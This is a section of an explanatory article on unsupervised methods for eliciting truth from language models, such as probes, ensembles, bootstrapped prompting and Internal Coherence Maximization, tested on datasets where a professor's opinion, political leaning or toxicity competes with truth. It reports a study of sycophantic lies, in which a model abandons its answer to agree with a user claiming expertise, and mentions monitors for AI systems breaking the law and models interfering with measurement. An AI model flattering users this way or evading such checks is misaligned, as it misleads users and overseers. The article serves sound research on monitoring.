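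## Tests on sycophancy, politics and toxicity, with ensembles and easy labels

Cluster-Norm's failure to filter out the professor's opinion is one result from a larger set of tests. Canavan and colleagues built datasets in which another feature competes with truth and ran about a dozen methods on them. Some of the methods were possible remedies that combine many probes, add easy questions with known answers, or do both. The tests below use Llama 3.1 8B, without instruction tuning, unless another model is named.

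### A professor, punctuation and tense

The maths test uses GSM8K problems with two solutions written by language models, one right and one wrong. The prompt gives the problem, both solutions and the claim that the first is more correct than the second. One prompt in the contrast pair ends in "True" and the other in "False". In each version of the test, the researchers picked one solution at random and made it stand out in one way.

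| What sets the chosen solution apart | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| The prompt mentions a professor who gave the same answer | a drop of more than 10 points |
| Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | within 5 points |
| Past or future tense instead of present | within 2 points |

All three features can mislead a probe in the same way as Alice's opinion. They fit the CCS loss equally well, so the loss can't explain why the professor feature misled the probe so much more than the tense feature did.

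Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model. This is plausible, but they did not measure salience separately, so their only evidence is the drop in accuracy they are trying to explain. A direct test would compare how much variance each feature adds to the differences between paired activations.

Unlike punctuation, a professor's opinion is also usually good evidence, so a model that has learned from human text should consider an answer more likely if a professor gave it. Some of the drop may therefore be reasonable deference, which leads to errors here only because the researchers assigned the opinion at random. The result still matters for questions that people can't answer reliably, because a method that repeats an expert's opinion adds nothing to it.

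### Fact-checks and news comments

The next two datasets naturally contain competing features. LIAR is a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement is labeled for factual correctness and political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. Civil Comments contains comments from news sites, labeled for toxicity, sexual explicitness and other features. The researchers changed the prompt to ask for one feature or the other.

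| Dataset | Feature the prompt asked for | Feature that most methods' answers matched |
|---|---|---|
| LIAR | political leaning | political leaning |
| LIAR | factual correctness | political leaning |
| Civil Comments | toxicity | toxicity |
| Civil Comments | sexual explicitness | toxicity at least about as well as explicitness |

In the second row, the only exceptions were ensembles of PCA probes, which matched factual correctness better than political leaning. In the last row, the only exception was bootstrapped few-shot prompting, which repeatedly shows the model its own earlier answers. Neither method was an exception on the other dataset.

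A lack of knowledge may explain part of the failure on LIAR. A model with 8 billion parameters may not have learned the facts needed to check a politician's figure for a state budget, while the wording of a statement often reveals its political leaning. Still, the PCA ensembles show that the activations contained at least some information about correctness. Lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for the failure on Civil Comments, since the text alone is enough to determine whether a comment is sexually explicit.

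These results also show that better prompts have limits. On CommonClaim, a more careful prompt raised the PCA probe's accuracy by 13 points, but on LIAR and Civil Comments, even naming the intended feature in the prompt was usually not enough for the probe to find it.

### Training on easy questions

The easy-to-hard method trains a probe on examples that people can label reliably. Canavan and colleagues used Marks and Tegmark's "larger than" statements, such as "Sixty-two is larger than fifty-one", with correct labels, then applied the probe unchanged to the hard tasks. In preliminary runs on the maths problems, adding more of Marks and Tegmark's datasets to the training data made little difference.

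A probe trained this way uses none of the hard training data, so it can't pick up a distractor from them or suffer from an imbalance in them. On the sequences of computer commands, this was a clear advantage with Llama 3.1 70B. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, the easy-to-hard probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, and no other method exceeded 0.75. With the 8B model it reached only 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS had reached when trained on balanced data. On LIAR and Civil Comments, the easy-to-hard probe followed the more salient feature, as most methods did.

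A second version trains one probe on both kinds of data. At each step, the program computes the CCS loss on the unlabelled hard problems and an ordinary supervised loss on the easy statements, then adjusts the weights to reduce a weighted sum of the two:

total loss = CCS loss on hard problems + λ × supervised loss on easy statements

The number λ sets how much the easy labels count. The first term is meant to find features that matter in the hard problems, and the second is meant to rule out features unrelated to truth.

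The "Banana" example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the professor's opinion moves the two texts of a hard pair to 3 and −3 along one direction, while truth moves them to 1 and −1 along another. The easy statements mention no professor, so they vary only along the truth direction. The table compares three probes with λ set to 1. The supervised loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gives the correct label.

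| Weight on professor's opinion | Weight on truth | CCS loss | Supervised loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The easy labels rule out the probe that tracks only the professor's opinion, because it gives every easy statement a probability of 0.5. But the mixed probe in the bottom row has the lowest loss. It labels the easy statements correctly, yet on the hard problems it still matches the professor's opinion whenever the professor is wrong, because its weight on that opinion (3) is larger than its weight on truth (1). The professor's opinion never varies in the easy data, so the easy labels can't penalise the weight on it.

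In this example, the remedy would be to add a professor to the easy statements and make the professor wrong half the time. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports results that support this. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five kinds of labelled true and false statements: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on all the datasets together, including the sycophantic lies, did well on all of them.

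The problem was smaller in Llama's base models, which had not had chat training. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of statement detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the 70B base model, compared with 0.62 in the chat model. Canavan and colleagues used base models, so their results may understate how badly easy labels transfer in the chat models people use.

Hard questions may also require a different probe from easy ones, even without a distractor. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) compared simple facts, such as which country a city is in, with tasks that require counting cities or doing arithmetic. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a linear probe could separate true from false statements in early to middle layers for facts, but only in later layers for sums and longer counting tasks. Probes for facts transferred poorly to tasks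 that needed intermediate results.

Testing a probe only on easy data may not show which layer to use. A probe trained on affirmative city statements scored almost perfectly on them from layer 4 onwards, but up to layer 10 it ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards. It handled negated statements well only in the middle layers.

### Combining many probes

Ensembles combine many probes because truth may be among the salient features even if it is not the most salient one. Canavan and colleagues used 128 or 256 probes, either random directions or the leading principal components of the pair differences. They took a weighted sum of the probes' scores, with the weights set by one of two rules.

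Under the first rule, consensus, the program adds the probes one at a time and compares each new probe's labels on the training set with those of the ensemble so far. If they agree on more than half of the examples, the new probe gets a weight of 1. Otherwise it gets −1, which reverses its answers. Without this step, probes that found the same feature with opposite signs would cancel out.

Consensus cannot favour truth over a more salient distractor, and it can make the distractor stronger. In the "Banana" example, about 80% of random probes sort the questions by the random word. The consensus rule gives these probes the same sign, so the word's effects add up, while their truth components still have random signs and mostly cancel. With 256 probes, the ensemble's score would typically depend on the word more than thirty times as strongly as on truth, compared with three times for a single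 probe that weights both equally.

The rule has little information to use when it is applied to principal components. Their scores are uncorrelated on the training data, so any two components usually agree on about half the examples, and the choice between 1 and −1 depends on small deviations from an even split.

Label-free reinforcement learning has a similar problem with majorities, since some methods reward a model for giving its own most common answer. In *Dual Consensus* (2026), Du, Cao and colleagues report that such training settles on popular wrong answers. Their method, which sets the training target with two stages of voting, did better than simple majority voting on eight benchmarks. It still uses no outside information, so it can't correct an error the model makes in both stages.

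The second rule uses the easy labels to choose between probes. It works in four steps.

1. Score the labelled easy statements with each probe and calculate its AUROC.
2. Subtract 0.5, divide by 0.1 and raise e (about 2.718) to that power.
3. Divide each result by the sum of all the results, so that the weights add up to 1.
4. On a hard problem, multiply each probe's score by its weight and add up the products.

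This example uses three made-up probes. In the hard problem, the first solution is right but the professor supports the second. A positive score means the probe rates the first solution as better.

| Feature the probe follows | AUROC on easy statements | Result of step 2 | Weight | Score on the hard problem | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 0.55 | 1.65 | 0.047 | −3 | −0.140 |
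| Truth | 0.85 | 33.12 | 0.936 | 1 | 0.936 |
| Length of the solution | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.017 | 1 | 0.017 |

The products add up to about 0.81, so the ensemble picks the right solution. With equal weights, the sum would have been −3 + 1 + 1 = −1, and the ensemble would have picked the wrong one.

Now suppose the professor probe scores 0.80 on the easy statements, perhaps because it responds to any claim that sounds agreeable. The weights become 0.373, 0.615 and 0.011, and the total is −0.49. The truth probe still has the highest weight, but the professor probe's scores are three times as large as the truth probe's, so the ensemble's answer now matches the professor's.

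Canavan and colleagues tried to correct for such differences in size by scaling every probe's scores to a variance of 1. This made the ensembles less accurate on the maths problems with the professor, possibly because later principal components vary little and contain mostly noise, and scaling makes that noise as large as the useful signals.

The rule has two other weaknesses. In a large ensemble, many weak probes can together outweigh a good one. If one probe out of 128 has an AUROC of 0.95 and the rest have 0.55, the best one gets only 30% of the weight. The rule also gives almost no weight to a probe with an AUROC of 0.15 unless the researcher reverses it first, even though it contains as much information as one with 0.85.

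The ensembles sometimes did better than single probes, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues don't explain why the PCA ensembles succeeded on LIAR but not on Civil Comments.

### Prompting a model with its own answers

Prompting methods don't use activations. The simplest improvement over zero-shot answers is few-shot prompting, which puts some labelled examples before the question. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses bootstrapped few-shot prompting, which gets the labels from the model itself.

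1. Ask the model each training question without examples and record its answers.
2. Put eight of these questions and answers in front of each training question and record the new answers.
3. Use the new answers as labels in a longer prompt, with 128 examples, for the test questions.

Bootstrapping can work even if the first answers are poor, because examples help a base model whether or not their labels are right. With four randomly labelled examples, accuracy was about 10 points higher on GSM8K and about 13 points higher on TruthfulQA than with no examples, probably because the examples show the model what kind of task it faces. Correct labels help more. Accuracy on GSM8K reached only about 61% with random labels, compared with about 68% with correct ones, and bootstrapping needed at least two rounds to close much of this gap.

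Bootstrapping succeeded on Civil Comments but not on LIAR, and it marked every liberal claim as correct in the mixture of maths and politics. Feeding answers back probably strengthens whatever pattern is clearest in the first round, whether or not that pattern is truth.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen and colleagues used a more elaborate method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), for the test on bloggers' gender. ICM searches for the set of labels with the highest score, where

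score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability is the sum of the model's log probabilities for each label, given all the other labelled examples. Contradictions are pairs of labels that can't both be right, such as "True" for two different answers to the same maths problem. The number α, initially 50, sets the balance between the two. The contradiction term prevents the search from giving every example the same label, which would make the labels easy to predict.

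Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up step by step.

1. Give eight examples random labels.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label the model considers most likely in view of the rest.
3. Change labels where necessary to remove contradictions.
4. Keep the changes if the score rises. If it falls, keep them with a probability that shrinks with the size of the drop and as the search goes on.
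5. Return to step 2.

Accepting some bad changes early keeps the search from getting stuck. Even when all eight initial labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

The table shows percentage accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B on the other two datasets. The Alpaca task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies.

| Dataset | CCS probe | Fine-tuning on ICM labels | Fine-tuning on reference labels |
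|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The reference labels are correct answers for the first two datasets and single human judgements for Alpaca. ICM came within about a point of the correct labels and beat the human judgements. The comparison with CCS is less fair, because fine-tuning changes the whole model but CCS doesn't.

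Some of the accuracy on TruthfulQA may also come from leaked information. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that the consistency rule for this dataset depends on which answers have the same correct label. One obviously false answer can therefore reveal that several others are false too.

Wen and colleagues also tested a concept that the model had no reason to consider. They paired poems so that only one in each pair mentioned the sun, and defined that poem as the better one. The prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, and they conclude that it can only bring out concepts that are salient to the model.

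The poem test was impossible by design, since nothing in the prompt hinted at the sun. A harder problem for ICM would be a distractor that is more salient than a concept the model does know. Suppose the model can predict each of 100 correct labels from the others with a probability of 0.9, and each of the professor's 100 choices with a probability of 0.99. Mutual predictability is then −10.5 for the correct labels and −1.0 for the professor's choices. Neither set contains a contradiction, so ICM would prefer the professor's choices, which score higher. Canavan and colleagues did not run ICM on their datasets. They used bootstrapping instead, which needs less compute and has similar accuracy.

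Replies to Wen and colleagues' post about ICM also compare the method to a search for salience. One person who replicated it tested it on everyday moral dilemmas and asked the model to explain its labels. The model had put restraint and self-care on one side and assertive, duty-bound action on the other. The replicator likened ICM to PCA because it had found a major source of variation. Fabien Roger, one of ICM's developers, built a probe on the same principle that at first came close to the supervised ceiling. In later tests, CCS did about as well as this probe. Shrivastava and colleagues, a team that includes Roger, explain that both methods reward a wide gap between the two groups of activations, whatever separates them.

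The team also had trouble reproducing the original ICM results with the published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the program had labelled all 256 examples. On the gender task, it peaked at about 65% and fell to about 60%. The search was also slow, because each step checks all the labels so far. Labelling 256 examples with the 70B model took hours on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. On Alpaca and GSM8K, fine-tuning on the model's own zero-shot answers, after removing contradictions, worked almost as well as fine-tuning on correct labels.

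A later paper, *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026), supports part of the original idea. The researchers used ICM to label survey questions the way people from a given country or political party would answer them. With these labels as examples, Llama-3.1-70B correctly predicted a country's most common answer on 71.7% of new questions, compared with 71.2% when the examples had real survey labels. When the researchers scrambled the ICM labels but kept the share of correct ones the same, accuracy fell by about eight points on both survey datasets.

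These results are compatible with Roger's doubts. A coherent set of labels can be more useful than a scrambled one even if simpler methods than ICM can find it. But coherence can also do harm, because labels that consistently agree with a professor or a party would teach the model that pattern just as effectively. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) presents a theory in which coherence amounts to a preference for behaviour to which the pretrained model already assigns high probability. The model may assign very high probability to a widespread human misconception.

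With ICM, OLMo-3-7B did worse than with no examples on three of four datasets, and ICM brought no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia. For such groups, Mahbub and colleagues asked people to label the questions on which the model was least certain, which worked better than labelling the same number of arbitrary questions. This is a sensible way to fill gaps in a model's knowledge, but it would be less useful against a salient distractor, because the model may be most confident where it follows the distractor.

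### Failures that go unnoticed

Shrivastava and colleagues could see the collapse on Alpaca only because they had the correct labels. They could also have used those labels to stop the search at 75%, but they argue that reporting this figure would be unfair, since someone without labels wouldn't know when to stop. Canavan and colleagues used labels both to choose the sign of their probes and to pick the layer where CCS did best on the unmodified maths problems.

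In actual use, such failures could go undetected for a long time. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a method for detecting when AI systems break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If the method sorted cases by some other feature, the results could still look plausible, and nobody would have the right answers to check them against, so the failure might be noticed only after serious harm.

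Good scores on standard benchmarks are weak evidence that a method avoids picking up other features. Shrivastava and colleagues nearly matched the results of training on correct labels with several simple methods, and concluded that this is not very hard on datasets like GSM8K and Alpaca. It was also easier because the training sets were small. With more than ten times as many examples, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by about 10 points, while the simple unsupervised methods gained less and some fell to 50–55%.

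Canavan and colleagues therefore advise developers to test new methods on data that contain the main difficulties of the intended use, such as salient distractors, unbalanced answers and questions without a clear answer. Researchers can use the team's datasets or build new ones. The team warns that passing these tests wouldn't be enough, because real tasks may contain problems that nobody has anticipated. The team did not test methods that fine-tune the model, or AI systems that deliberately interfere with the measurement.

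A researcher can test whether a method is affected by a suspected distractor without knowing any correct answers. In the maths test, one could change the professor's number from one solution's answer to the other's and run the method again. The right solution stays the same, so if the method's choice changes, that choice depended at least partly on the professor's number. This check only works for distractors the researcher already suspects, and it is much harder to apply to political leaning, because rewriting a statement to change its leaning may also change whether it is true.
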